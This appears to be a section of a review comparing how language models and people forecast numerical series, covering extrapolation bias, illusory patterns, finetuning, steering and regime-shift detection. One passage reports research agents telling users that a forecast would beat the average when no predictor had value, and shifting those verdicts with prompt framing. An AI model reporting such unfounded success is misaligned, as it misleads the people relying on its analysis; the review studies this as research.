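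A misleading question can also change a sensible forecaster's prior. If 95 out of 100 people who ask for "the regularity" have a real one in mind, the prior probability that one exists should be 95%. This makes it hard to separate complying with the question from expecting order. But no prior justifies presenting a rule that fits the first two numbers and contradicts the third. A forecaster who is certain that a rule exists but can't find it should say that they can't find it.

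The model could sometimes detect these mistakes. When o3 judged its own 100 explanations of random series, it accepted only 52. It had an advantage as judge because the prompt included how each series had been generated, but checking a proposed rule against five numbers doesn't require that information. Ishikawa and colleagues suggest that models may feel a kind of compulsion to answer. A plainer description is that training rewards answering, and nothing in the first prompt indicated that "I can't find one" would count as an answer.

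The errors that remained with the second prompt are better evidence about the models' expectations. Gemini 2.5 Flash called only 30% of the random series random and gave unacceptable explanations for the rest. Together, the five models called only 36% of the rising random series random, about half the rate for the unordered ones. A steady rise seems to be enough to make models expect an exact rule. For 5, 8, 14, 24, 31, GPT-4.1 answered that the series alternately adds 3 and 6, which is true only of the first two steps. The paper doesn't specify which of the two prompts produced this answer.

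Models' answers to series with one wrong number suggest a preference for simple rules. For 1, 9, 17, 25, 32, o3 said that each number is eight more than the last, although the final step is seven. "Add eight" is a good guess at what produced the series, and 40 or 41 would be a good forecast of the next number, but o3 was wrong to leave out the exception. For 1, −5, 25, −125, 626, Gemini did mention the exception, saying that the series follows the powers of −5 except that the last term is one too large.

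Allowing "random" also had a drawback that doesn't show in the scores. OpenAI's o4-mini answered "random" for 59% of the difference series with one error, and each of these answers counted as a success even though the series followed a rule almost perfectly. The second prompt did no harm on the perfectly regular series. It seems to have made the models quicker to give up on a pattern, but they still recognized the obvious ones.

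The study has no human participants, so it can't show whether people would do better or worse with the same prompts. Its scores also depend on how o3 graded the explanations. The researchers tested o3 on 21 explanations they had labelled themselves as acceptable or not, and its labels differed from theirs only once. That is accurate enough for differences as large as the one between 13% and 76%, but not for small gaps between models.

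### Patterns in unordered statements

*Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models infer connections from facts that have no order. In one task, 100 people and nine models read reports about two companies and chose one to invest in. The larger company had 16 good reports and 8 bad ones, and the smaller had 8 good and 4 bad. Since two thirds of each company's reports were good, the researchers expected an unbiased chooser to pick each company half the time. People picked the smaller one 40% of the time, and the models picked it 31% of the time on average.

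But preferring the larger company can be perfectly rational. With the flat prior from the coin examples, the estimated chance that its next report is good is

(16 + 1) / (24 + 2) = 0.654

and for the smaller company it is

(8 + 1) / (12 + 2) = 0.643

The estimate for the larger company is also less uncertain, with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points compared with 12. The difference is small, but the task forces a choice, so someone who makes this calculation should choose the larger company every time. They should choose the smaller one only if they expect more than two thirds of a typical company's reports to be good.

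Mai and colleagues ran a more demanding version in which the larger company had 14 good and 8 bad reports, and the smaller still had 8 and 4. With a flat prior, the smaller company now comes out slightly ahead. Three of the four models tested still preferred the larger one, though GPT-5.2 did so only 59% of the time. That preference could still be reasonable for a cautious investor or one with a firmer prior. For example, someone who starts with the equivalent of five good and five bad reports would estimate 0.594 for the larger company and 0.591 for the smaller.

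In another task, people and models rated how strongly two events in an ambiguous story were connected, on a scale from 1 to 7 with 4 meaning "uncertain". People averaged 4.3 and the models 5.4. The models did respond to evidence, since the four tested further gave ratings of about 2.6 when the order of events counted against a connection. Their high ratings for the ambiguous stories may be related to the invented number rules, because mentioning two events together and then asking how they are linked already suggests that they are.

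## Whether size, reasoning or further training removes the tendency

Most of the evidence on extrapolation comes from models released between 2022 and 2025, and larger or better-trained models might behave differently. Two studies from 2026 gave language models the AR(1) task, and their results seem to disagree. Bini and colleagues found that large models' one-step-ahead forecasts were almost unbiased, while Gao and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B overreacted at every level of persistence. The interpretation of each result depends on how the study measured overreaction.

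### Large and small models on the human forecasting task

Bini and colleagues repeated the experiment of Afrouzi and colleagues with models in place of people. They simulated 100 series at each of the six original values of ρ. Each model saw a chart of 40 values and forecast the next two. The researchers then added one value to the chart and asked again, for five rounds in all. They estimated implied persistence from

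forecast of xₜ₊ₛ = c + ρ̂ˢxₜ + error

where s is the number of steps ahead.

The study classed GPT-4 (2023), Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro (both 2024) as large models, and GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash (all 2024) as small. In one-step-ahead forecasts, the large models' implied persistence was close to the true value at every ρ. The small models' implied persistence was too high, and the excess was greatest at low ρ, as it is in people.

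Size may not be the whole reason. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o, which scores slightly higher than GPT-4 on the general-knowledge benchmark that Bini and colleagues list. Google distilled Gemini 1.5 Flash from Gemini 1.5 Pro, training it to imitate the larger model, so the two differ in training as well as size.

In the same study, 12 models answered ten classic questions about beliefs, 100 times each. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten, Gemini 1.5 Flash to five and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro to two. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did so on eight, but Llama 3 70B, which also counted as large, did so on only five. Across all the questions, large models were about 24 percentage points more likely to answer rationally than small ones of the same generation, and about 41 points more likely than their predecessors. These scores are weaker evidence than the forecasts, which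 used freshly simulated series that a model can't have memorised. Many of the ten questions are famous, such as the one about Linda the bank teller, and a model can learn the answers from textbooks.

The large models' one-step forecasts became more biased when the prompt included the AR(1) formula but not the value of ρ, whereas people's forecasts hardly change when they learn the formula. Bini and colleagues suggest that the extra information overloads the models. Part of the reason could be that the prompt limited ρ to between 0 and 1. A forecaster who can rule out negative values should estimate ρ as slightly above zero when the data alone would give an estimate of zero, but that would justify only a small upward shift, and only at low ρ.

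Reacting less than people do to the latest result can make forecasts worse. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) repeats an experiment on forecasting demand, in which a coefficient α measures how strongly forecasts respond to the latest result. The best α is 0 in a stable environment, where people's was 0.59, and 0.94 in an unstable one, where people's was 0.89. All the models tested, including GPT-4 and Qwen-72B, reacted less than people in both environments, so they were closer to the best α in the stable environment and further from it in the unstable one.

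### Why the bias seems to return five steps ahead

When Bini and colleagues asked for forecasts five steps ahead, even the large models had an implied persistence well above the true persistence ρ, again mostly when ρ was low. The researchers compare this with people, who also overreact more at longer horizons. But the implied persistence is the fifth root of the slope, which makes very small responses look large.

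Consider a forecaster who knows that the draws are independent but doesn't know their mean. A sensible forecast is the average of the 40 values seen so far, which gives the latest value a weight of 1/40, or 0.025. One step ahead, the implied persistence is therefore 0.025, which looks nearly perfect. Five steps ahead the forecast is the same, but the implied persistence is

ρ̂ = 0.025^(1/5) ≈ 0.48

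A last value of 50 moves this forecast by only 1.25, yet by this measure the forecast looks like a heavy overreaction. The gap is smaller at higher persistence. A forecaster who knows that ρ is 0.6 and estimates the mean in the same way has an implied persistence of about 0.63 one step ahead and 0.67 five steps ahead.

So a forecaster with no bias towards recent values would, like the large models, show an implied persistence that is about right at one step and too high at five, especially at low ρ. The models may still overreact by more than this. To find out, researchers would need to compare them with a forecaster who has to estimate the mean, and report the slopes as well as their fifth roots. The same caution applies to people's long-range forecasts, but not to their one-step forecasts, because an implied persistence of 0.45 on independent draws is far too high for this explanation.

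### Qwen3-32B and a measure that can't tell forecasters apart

Gao and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B, released in 2025, the last 40 values of each series as text and asked how much the series would change over the next one and two steps. They set the temperature to zero, which removes nearly all randomness from the answers. They calculated the error-on-revision coefficient b, which is negative when forecasters revise too far. It ranged from −0.456 when the series' persistence, ρ, was 0 to −0.260 when ρ was 1, and was statistically significant at every value of ρ tested. People also overreact most to the least persistent series, so Gao and colleagues regard this as a replication of the human result.

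This need not conflict with the other study, whose small models also overreacted. Qwen3-32B, with 32 billion weights, is close to them in size if unofficial estimates are right. Those estimates put Claude 3 Haiku at about 20 billion weights and Gemini 1.5 Flash at about 30 billion, compared with roughly a trillion for each of the three large models.

Asking models to forecast changes may have added to the effect. If the draws are independent with a mean of zero and the last value was 50, the right answer is a change of −50. A model that tends not to forecast such a large change will stay close to the last value, which amounts to strong extrapolation. Gao and colleagues chose this format because they think people looking at a chart also start from the last value.

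The bigger difficulty is b itself. Random noise in a forecast pushes b below zero, and the problem goes further than noise. Suppose that the draws are independent and that a forecaster's one-step and two-step forecasts of the same value are unrelated to each other. Then

b = −V₁ / (V₁ + V₂)

where V₁ is the variance of the one-step forecasts and V₂ that of the two-step forecasts. If the variances are equal, b is −0.5, however large or small they are and whatever the forecasts are based on. The table shows this for four forecasters who use the same rule at both horizons.

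| Forecast on independent draws | Implied persistence | b |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last value | 1 | −0.5 |
| A tenth of the last value | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| The last value with its sign reversed | −1 | −0.5 |
| A fresh random number around zero | 0 | −0.5 |

The third forecaster expects reversals, much like someone with the gambler's fallacy, but has the same b as the forecaster who extrapolates fully. Implied persistence distinguishes the two. Random errors unrelated to the last value don't distort this measure, because they average out when the slope is estimated and only make the estimate less precise.

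When ρ was 0, Qwen3-32B's forecasts had a standard deviation of 18.9 one step ahead and 21.2 two steps ahead. For unrelated forecasts with these standard deviations, the formula gives a b of −0.44, almost the same as the −0.456 that Gao and colleagues found. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the −0.456 about how much the model extrapolated.

The way b changes with ρ isn't distinctive either. A forecaster who always repeats the last value has a b of −(1 − ρ)/2, which also shrinks as persistence rises and reaches zero on a random walk. Repeating the last value therefore can't explain Qwen3-32B's b of −0.260 on random walks. That value could come from following trends, by adding about 40% of the last step to every forecast, or from random errors with a standard deviation of about 15, and b alone isn't enough to tell which.

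The spread of the forecasts is more informative. When ρ was 0.2, the forecasts had a standard deviation of 21.1, compared with 20.4 for the series. When ρ was 0.8, the figures were 34.5 and 33.3. Good forecasts should vary less than the series, and much less when persistence is low. We would expect a model that stays near the last value to produce forecasts that vary as much as the series. Strong extrapolation is therefore still the most likely explanation, but a regression of the forecasts on the last value would settle the question.

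### Training the model on better forecasts

Gao and colleagues then tried to remove the tendency by finetuning, using a method called low-rank adaptation. A language model contains large tables of weights, and this method leaves them unchanged while adding a small correction to some of them:

output = W₀x + BAx

W₀ is the original table, x is the input to that part of the network, and A and B are much smaller tables that the training adjusts. If W₀ has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it holds 25 million weights. With an inner dimension of 16, A and B together hold 160,000, or 0.64% as many. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as before. The training run cost a few hundred dollars.

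The researchers trained the model on about 30,000 examples from 128 new series at each of the six values of ρ. Each example paired a history with the best possible forecast, calculated from the known process, instead of the value that actually came next. This kept the noise in the outcomes out of the training targets. They tested the model on series it had not seen.

The table gives b before and after training, and the standard deviation of the one-step forecasts. The values in the column for the best forecast follow from the process itself.

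| ρ | b before | b after | Best forecast's spread | Spread before | Spread after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.456 | −0.073 | 0 | 18.9 | 4.0 |
| 0.2 | −0.448 | −0.059 | 4.1 | 21.1 | 6.1 |
| 0.4 | −0.365 | −0.068 | 8.7 | 21.3 | 9.5 |
| 0.6 | −0.362 | −0.045 | 15.0 | 24.9 | 14.8 |
| 0.8 | −0.315 | −0.003 | 26.7 | 34.5 | 25.9 |

On random walks, b went from −0.260 before training to −0.027 after. None of the values after training is statistically significant, and Gao and colleagues conclude that training corrected the bias. The spreads are better evidence for this, since they moved most of the way to the ideal at low persistence and nearly matched it at high persistence.

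The improvement in b is misleading at low persistence, because the two-step forecasts remained poor. When ρ was 0, they should all have been zero, but their median was 10.1 and their standard deviation 12.1. Putting the new standard deviations, 4.0 for one-step forecasts and 12.1 for two-step forecasts, into the formula gives a b of about −0.10, close to the −0.073 in the table. b was small largely because the two-step forecasts varied much more than the one-step forecasts. If the two-step forecasts had been as good as the one-step forecasts, b would have been near −0.5.

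### From simulated series to share returns

Gao and colleagues also finetuned Qwen3-32B separately on share returns. Before training, it forecast the next month's return for companies in the S&P 500 from the previous 12 months, without names or dates. Here they measured the weight on each past return directly, so noise in the forecasts is not a problem. They also tested two prompts. In one they told the model to be a sophisticated rational investor, and in the other they explained extrapolation bias and told the model to avoid it. The table shows how much a forecast changed when the latest month's return was ten percentage points higher, in data from 2016 to 2024.

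| Version | Change in next month's figure (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Original model | +3.9 |
| Rational-investor prompt | +4.3 |
| Warning about extrapolation | +2.3 |
| Finetuned model | −1.2 |
| Actual returns | −0.5 |

The warning helped more than the instruction to be rational, as Chen and colleagues also found with GPT-4o. Finetuning had a far larger effect, moving the weight on the latest month from 0.394 to −0.120, so that the model predicted a reversal. This time the training targets were actual returns from 2001 to 2011, because nobody knows the best possible forecast for a share.

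The new forecasts overcorrected, predicting more than twice as much reversal as occurred. They were also far too optimistic. The average forecast rose from 1.1% a month, which matched actual returns, to 2.9%, which compounds to about 41% a year. Higher forecasts now went with higher returns, whereas the original model's forecasts had a slight negative relation to returns. But the new relation was weak, with each extra percentage point in the forecast going with only 0.14 points of extra return. The training replaced extrapolation with a rough expectation of reversal, which improved the ranking of shares but not the prediction of how high returns would be.

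### Changing the model's internal signals

Steering alters a model's behaviour without retraining it. Researchers compare the network's internal activity on two kinds of prompt, work out the typical difference, and subtract it from the activity while the model answers. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied steering to biases such as anchoring, where an irrelevant number shifts an estimate. Across four families of bias, steering lowered the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%.

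When steered against judgment biases, Llama-3.3-70B lost almost none of its general ability, but Qwen2.5-72B lost up to 19 percentage points (both models are from 2024). Prompts meant to reduce these biases instead lowered accuracy by 4.4%.

None of these tests asked a model to continue a series, so they show only that steering might work on extrapolation. It is also unclear what the steering removed. One prompt in each pair told the model to trust a mental shortcut and the other told it to distrust it, so the difference in the model's internal activity may partly reflect how it represents that instruction. To target extrapolation, researchers could compare the model's activity when it forecasts the same series with a high weight on the latest value and with a low one.

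### What retraining can show about the cause

Gao and colleagues' finetuning results are compatible with their view that extrapolation comes from human text and human raters, but don't support it over the alternatives. Finetuning could change the tendency whether it came from commentators, from persistent numerical data or from a general tendency to favour recent tokens. It could presumably also make an unbiased model extrapolate, but this wouldn't explain why the model had been unbiased before.

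The results are evidence against the idea that this type of network can't produce good one-step forecasts of AR(1) series. However, the researchers didn't test whether the training carries over to other series, which would have revealed more about the cause. If a model finetuned only on unlabelled AR(1) series also stopped extrapolating from share returns, that would suggest one general tendency behind both. If it still predicted high returns for last month's winners, a habit tied to financial language would become more plausible.

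To help locate the origin of the bias, researchers could give a base model and its later versions the same bare list of numbers to continue and compare their implied persistence. If the base model forecast well and the bias appeared only after training on human ratings, the raters would be the likely source. This is plausible, because Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which instruction tuning amplified some biases. Bini and colleagues suspect that human feedback makes models' attitudes to risk more human-like and that more data and computing power make their beliefs more accurate, but they did not test either idea.

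If the base model already extrapolated, all three explanations would remain possible, and distinguishing them would require controlling the training text. Researchers could remove the passages in which people expect trends to continue, or keep those passages and replace persistent numerical series, such as tables of prices or temperatures, with less persistent ones. If models inherit the tendency from what people write about trends, removing the passages should reduce extrapolation. If they learn their prior from the data, changing the numbers should matter more. If neither change made much difference, a general preference for recent tokens would be the better explanation. Using small models would make these experiments affordable, though their forecasts might be too poor to interpret.

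### Whether reasoning brings models closer to people or to the best answer

Chen and colleagues found that asking GPT-4o to think step by step barely reduced its extrapolation. Newer models are trained much more extensively to reason, and the best comparison of their reasoning with people's comes from a different kind of task. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) used a game with four buttons. One button shows red 90% of the time and the other three show red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons blocked in each round, and then has to name the biased one.

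Bayes' rule gives the best final answer. Each red multiplies the odds of a button being the biased one by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and each green multiplies them by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. After two reds from one button and no other presses, the chance that it is the biased one is

1.8² / (1.8² + 3) ≈ 52%

A single green as the first result would instead lower a button's chance from 25% to about 6%.

People found the biased button in about 61% of games, and the best model, GPT-5 mini (2025), did about as well. Longer games provide more evidence, but only models that reasoned at length did better in them. The researchers separated two sources of failure, pressing uninformative buttons and drawing the wrong conclusion from the results. Extended reasoning mainly improved the conclusions, and some models drew better ones than people did. It improved the choice of buttons much less, and the best quarter of the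 human players still chose clearly better than the models.

Reasoning also made the models' beliefs develop more like people's during a game. People reach fairly good conclusions in this game, so beliefs that move towards the best answer will usually move towards people's too. The greater similarity doesn't mean that reasoning makes models imitate human errors.

GPT-5 (2025) did better than people at a task involving probability judgments. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) compared its judgments about politics with those of human participants. People sometimes rate "A and B" as more likely than A and also more likely than B, although it can't be more likely than either. GPT-5 sometimes rated the combination above one of the two events, but never above both. The probabilities it gave to an event and its opposite almost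 always added up to 100%.

The AR(1) task would better test whether reasoning makes a model's forecasts more human or more accurate, because people's forecasts are far from the best forecast when persistence is low. On independent draws, the model's implied persistence would move towards 0.45 if reasoning made it more human and towards zero if reasoning made it more accurate. No published study appears to have compared the same model with and without reasoning on this task.

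### The models of late 2026

No one appears to have published implied persistence for the strongest models of late 2026. The closest evidence concerns whether they find predictability in data that contain none. *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (Liu, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and the older Qwen3-32B. Each model worked as an agent that could write and run code. It received 700 months of simulated returns and eight possible predictors, and had to decide whether it could build a forecast that would beat the historical average, with the option of concluding that no such forecast existed.

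In 110 of the samples, no predictor had any value. Opus 5.5 still reported that its forecast would win in 34% of them, Sol in 16%, Terra in 44% and Qwen3-32B in 35%. A conventional regression test, corrected for the number of predictors, gave a false alarm in 8%. The instructions didn't set a standard of evidence, so the agents broke no rule. Someone who checks eight useless predictors separately, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, will get at least one false alarm 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%, of the time. We would therefore expect rates of this size from an ordinary search that makes too little allowance for the number of attempts.

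The newer models did respond to real evidence. When one predictor explained 1% of the variation in returns, Opus 5.5 reported success in 74% of samples, compared with 36% of similar samples with no useful predictor. Qwen3-32B's rate rose only from 40% to 44%. But when Liu loosened the regression test until it gave as many false alarms as each agent, none of the three newer models was clearly better than the test at detecting real predictors.

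The agents' conclusions also depended on what the prompt led them to expect. In a separate set of simulated samples, Opus 5.5 reported success 32% of the time when told that such forecasts were very unlikely to work, and 61% when told that earlier research had found a real signal. For Sol, the figures were 19% and 59%. Some shift is reasonable, since earlier research is evidence, but the data were identical in both cases.

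Adding one sentence to the instructions cut false alarms to 3% for Opus 5.5, 1% for Terra and none for Sol. The sentence told the agents to report success only if they could reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% level, allowing for everything they had tried. But the agents then missed many more real predictors. Detection rates fell from 74% to 45% for Opus 5.5, from 71% to 15% for Terra and from 59% to 6% for Sol. The stricter standard accounts for most of that loss, but Sol and Terra seem to have been more cautious than necessary, since a regression test with a 1% false alarm rate would still have found about 25% of the real predictors.

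## How people and models judge whether a process has changed

A forecaster who has found a real pattern still has to notice when it stops holding. *Detecting Regime Shifts* (Massey and Wu, 2005) describes two companies that misjudged whether a change would last. In the late 1980s, Xerox saw Japanese chipmakers moving towards an X-ray-based manufacturing method and shifted significant resources to it, expecting a lasting change that never came. A decade earlier, the bicycle maker Schwinn had dismissed mountain bikes as a fad, and it lost its dominance of the American market as a result.

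Both companies had to decide whether surprising news was noise or the first sign of a regime shift, a change in the process that generates a sequence. The right reaction depends on the news, how noisy such news usually is, and how often the process changes.

### The rule for a one-way change

Massey and Wu's experiments use a simple version of the problem. A computer draws balls from a mostly red urn, and before each draw it may switch permanently to a mostly blue one. The forecaster sees each ball but not which urn it came from.

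Let p be the probability that the switch has already happened, and q the chance of a switch in any one period. Before looking at the next ball, the forecaster should raise p to

p + (1 − p)q

because the switch may have happened since the last draw. The forecaster then converts this probability into odds and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the ball's colour is under the new regime than under the old one. If the urns are 60% red and 60% blue, a blue ball has a likelihood ratio of 60/40, or 1.5. If they are 90% red and 90% blue, the ratio is 9. A red ball divides the odds by the same number.

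Suppose q is 5% and the process certainly starts with the red urn. Before the first ball, the probability of a switch is 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. If the first ball is blue and the ratio is 1.5, the odds become 1.5 to 19, a probability of about 7%. With a ratio of 9, they become 9 to 19, or about 32%. The table extends the calculation to a second blue ball and to other values of q.

| Chance of change per period | Likelihood ratio | Probability of change after one blue ball | After two |
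|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.5 | 3% | 7% |
| 2% | 9 | 16% | 65% |
| 5% | 1.5 | 7% | 17% |
| 5% | 9 | 32% | 83% |
| 20% | 1.5 | 27% | 52% |
| 20% | 9 | 69% | 97% |

A change in the process can therefore be very unlikely or almost certain after the same two blue balls. Someone who answered 50% whenever they saw two blue balls would react far too much in the first row and far too little in the last.

A reassuring signal also may not lower the probability of a switch. With a q of 5% and a ratio of 1.5, a red ball after the first blue one raises the probability slightly, to about 8%. The red ball is evidence against a switch, but not enough to offset the extra period in which one could have happened.

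### What people neglect

Massey and Wu predicted that people would react mainly to the balls and too little to the process behind them, a tendency they call system neglect. The idea builds on work by Griffin and Tversky, who found that people judge evidence more by how striking it is than by how reliable it is. Suppose a coin is biased 70% towards either heads or tails. Getting 32 heads in 60 flips is stronger evidence of a bias towards heads than getting 4 heads in 5, because the strength of the evidence depends on the number of heads minus the number of tails, which is 4 in the first case and 3 in the second. Most people find the 4 heads in 5 flips more convincing.

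System neglect should produce overreaction where change is rare and signals are noisy, and underreaction where change is common and signals are precise. This prediction is relative, so people could underreact everywhere and still fit it, as long as they underreacted most where change is common and signals are precise.

In the first experiment, 40 people at the University of Chicago saw series of ten balls, and after each ball they estimated the probability that the switch had happened. There were 12 settings, with q between 2% and 20% and likelihood ratios of 1.5, 3 and 9. The screen showed these numbers throughout, so participants had everything they needed to apply the rule.

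Massey and Wu compared each change in a participant's estimate with the change Bayes' rule required, given that participant's own previous estimate. In the most unstable and precise setting, a blue ball typically raised estimates by 11.6 percentage points when it should have raised them by 23.1. In the most stable and noisy setting, it raised them by 2.2 points instead of 5.6. The shortfall in points was much larger in the first setting, as predicted, but as a share of the correct change it was slightly larger in the second, so this comparison alone only weakly supports the hypothesis.

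The model that Massey and Wu fitted to the estimates is more convincing. It allows people to behave as if q and the likelihood ratio had different values from those on the screen. The results work out as follows:

| Number on the screen | Number that fits people's estimates |
|---|---|
| 2% chance of change | about 3.4% |
| 20% chance of change | about 10% |
| Likelihood ratio of 1.5 | about 2.1 |
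| Likelihood ratio of 9 | about 5.5 |

People did distinguish between the settings, but they treated them as more alike than they were.

Random error could produce some of this pattern. When the correct answer is close to 100%, an error can hardly make someone's answer too high, so it will look like underreaction. To address this, Massey and Wu ran a second experiment with series whose correct final answers were about 40%, 50% or 60% in every setting. For example, the correct answer is 41% after three reds followed by three blues when q is 5% and the ratio is 1.5. It is also 41% after red, red, blue, red, blue, red when q is 15% and the ratio is 4. The pattern persisted, and for 29 of the 32 participants, most comparisons between settings went in the predicted direction.

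In a third experiment, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball. In the most stable and noisy setting, they first predicted blue when the correct probability of a switch averaged only 11%. In the most unstable and precise setting, they waited until it was 90%. The 11% is the more serious error, because a perfect forecaster in the stable setting would wait until the probability was a little over 50%. The 90% is a smaller error than it appears, because a single blue ball in the unstable setting raises the probability from a low level to between 70% and 80%, so even a perfect forecaster would be well past 50% before predicting blue.

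The simple rule of always predicting the colour of the last ball comes close to this behaviour. Someone following it would first predict blue at somewhere between 4% and 13% in the stable setting, and between 70% and 80% in the unstable one. A fixed reaction to the latest value is therefore enough to create strong system neglect. This matters for language models because several studies have found that they give the latest value extra weight.

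### Whether experience cures it

Massey and Wu's participants moved to a new setting after every series, so they had little chance to get used to any one setting. In *Learning to detect change*, Li, Massey and Wu (2025) gave 240 students 20 series each, all from the same setting. After each series, the students learned whether a switch had happened and, if so, when.

System neglect shrank only modestly. Over the whole experiment, 43 of 48 comparisons between settings went in the predicted direction, and in the last four series 40 of 48 still did. The students earned an average of $11.05 under a payment scheme that rewarded accurate probabilities. They would have earned $12.95 by applying Bayes' rule exactly and $8.00 by always answering 50%. Their earnings showed no clear overall improvement relative to those from Bayes' rule, and the limited learning occurred mostly where signals were precise.

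Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how consistent the feedback was. They approximated Bayes' rule by adding a fixed amount to the estimate after a blue ball and usually subtracting a fixed amount after a red one. The best amount to add was 5 percentage points in the most stable and noisy setting, and 58 in the most unstable and precise one. A student who added 25 points in both would overreact in the first and underreact in the second.

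A student has to learn the right amount from series that may be misleading. In one setting, with a likelihood ratio of 9 and a q of 2%, the best habit for one series would have earned an average of 76 cents in the others, where the maximum was 80 cents. In another, with a ratio of 3 and a q of 10%, the best habit for one series would have earned an average of only 22 cents in the others and lost money in some, so students there could draw a sensible lesson from one series and do worse on the next.

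The pattern also appears outside the urn task. In *Decision Making Under Impending Regime Shifts*, Seifert, Ulu and Guha (2023) studied it in pricing decisions, where people's choices also depend on their attitudes to risk.

### Forecasting demand that may be drifting

Language models have taken a related test in which people forecast a number. Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen (2011), in *Demand Forecasting Behavior*, had participants forecast the demand for a product one period ahead. Demand follows

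demand = underlying level + temporary shock

underlying level = previous level + permanent shock

The temporary shocks have a standard deviation of 10. The stable setting has no permanent shocks, so the underlying level stays constant. In the unstable setting, permanent shocks with a standard deviation of 40 make the underlying level follow a random walk.

A good forecaster corrects each forecast by a fraction α of the last error:

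new forecast = old forecast + α × (actual demand − old forecast)

The best α depends on W, the variance of the permanent shocks divided by that of the temporary ones:

best α = 2 / (1 + √(1 + 4/W))

In the unstable setting, W is 1,600/100, or 16, and the best α is 0.94. As W approaches zero, so does the best α. If the forecast was 500 and demand turned out to be 550, the new forecast should be about 547 in the unstable setting and still 500 in the stable one. (An α of exactly zero assumes that the forecaster already knows the average.)

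*Replication Report for “Demand Forecasting Behavior”* (Katok, Hyndman and colleagues, 2023) gives the original participants' α as 0.39 in the stable setting and 0.70 in the unstable one. When the team repeated the experiment, α was 0.37 and 0.79 for 135 students in Dallas, and 0.29 and 0.79 for 139 students in Michigan. Each group overreacted in the stable setting and underreacted in the unstable one.

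Demand in the stable setting is an AR(1) process with no persistence. People react to it a bit less strongly than in the study by Afrouzi and colleagues, which found a reaction of 0.45 for such series.

The evidence of underreaction is stronger in the replications than in the original study. The regression that gives α has a separate term for the latest change in demand, which had a weight of 0.31 in the original study's unstable setting. When demand jumps after a steady spell, the forecast error and the change in demand are the same size, so the original participants moved their forecasts by about the whole jump (0.70 + 0.31). In the replications, the weight on the latest change was close to zero, and forecasts moved by only about 0.8 of the jump.

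### Language models on the demand task

*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* repeated the experiment with 11 language models released between 2022 and 2024. For each model, 67 simulated managers made 50 forecasts, seeing the last 30 weeks of demand each time. All 11 models overreacted in the stable setting and underreacted in the unstable one.

The paper's conclusion that every model reacted less than people depends on the values it gives for people, 0.59 and 0.89. The paper doesn't show how it got these values, and they are well above those from the original experiment and both replications, which used a regression of the same form. This is surprising because the paper says its human data come from the same replication project, described in *A Replication Study of Operations Management Experiments in Management Science* (2023). With the values that Katok and colleagues report, the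 conclusion holds for only some models.

The table includes the six models for which the paper gives both values of α. Its last two columns show what each α would cost. For someone who always uses the same α, the average squared forecast error settles at

n² + (α²n² + c²) / (α(2 − α))

where n and c are the standard deviations of the temporary and permanent shocks. The typical error is the square root of this. The calculation leaves out the other terms in the regression, so it is only a rough guide to how well people and models actually forecast.

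| Forecaster | α, stable | α, unstable | Typical error, stable | Typical error, unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0 | 0.94 | 10.0 | 42.4 |
| People, original | 0.39 | 0.70 | 11.1 | 43.7 |
| People, Dallas | 0.37 | 0.79 | 11.1 | 42.9 |
| People, Michigan | 0.29 | 0.79 | 10.8 | 42.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.36 | 0.71 | 11.0 | 43.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.40 | 0.52 | 11.2 | 47.2 |
| GPT-4 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 10.4 | 54.9 |
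| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 10.4 | 60.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 10.2 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.08 | 0.20 | 10.2 | 67.6 |

Only the three OpenAI models and DeepSeek-V3 reacted less than people in both settings. Llama 3.3 was within the human range in both. Qwen 2.5 was further from the best α than any of the human groups in both settings, though only slightly in the stable one.

The paper's suggestion that the models are on average more rational than people is hard to accept for this task. The four models that reacted least gained very little in the stable setting, where even people's overreaction raises the typical error by only about a tenth. In the unstable setting, these models' α would raise it by between 30% and 60%, compared with 1% to 3% for people. Kremer and colleagues found that people's misjudgments did more harm in the stable setting, whereas these models' misjudgments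 would do more harm in the unstable one.

System neglect means adjusting too little between settings, and most of the models adjusted less than people did. The best α rises by 0.94 from the stable setting to the unstable one. People's α rose by 0.31 to 0.50, and Llama 3.3's rose by 0.35. For the other five models in the table, it rose by 0.11 to 0.17.

A low α in the stable setting may not reflect good judgment. In some of the paper's other tasks, Llama 3.3 tended to repeat its previous decision under uncertainty. A forecaster with that habit would appear to have good judgment while the process was stable, but would adjust slowly if it changed.

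### How much the match with people means

The direction of the bias is easy to reproduce here because the best values of α are close to 0 and 1, the two ends of the normal range. Any forecaster who uses an α between 0 and 0.94 in both settings will seem to overreact in one and underreact in the other. A forecaster who used 0.2 everywhere, without knowing that the settings differed, would pass. This probably explains why even the smallest models passed, including one with 3 billion weights that failed most of the paper's other experiments.

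Thirty weeks of demand should be enough to tell the two settings apart. In the stable setting, values stay within a few tens of the average, while in the unstable one the underlying level typically wanders by more than 200 over that time. A forecaster who has to work out how often the process changes could reasonably show some insensitivity to the setting, but with such a clear difference in the data, it is hard to explain the small adjustments as the caution of a good Bayesian.

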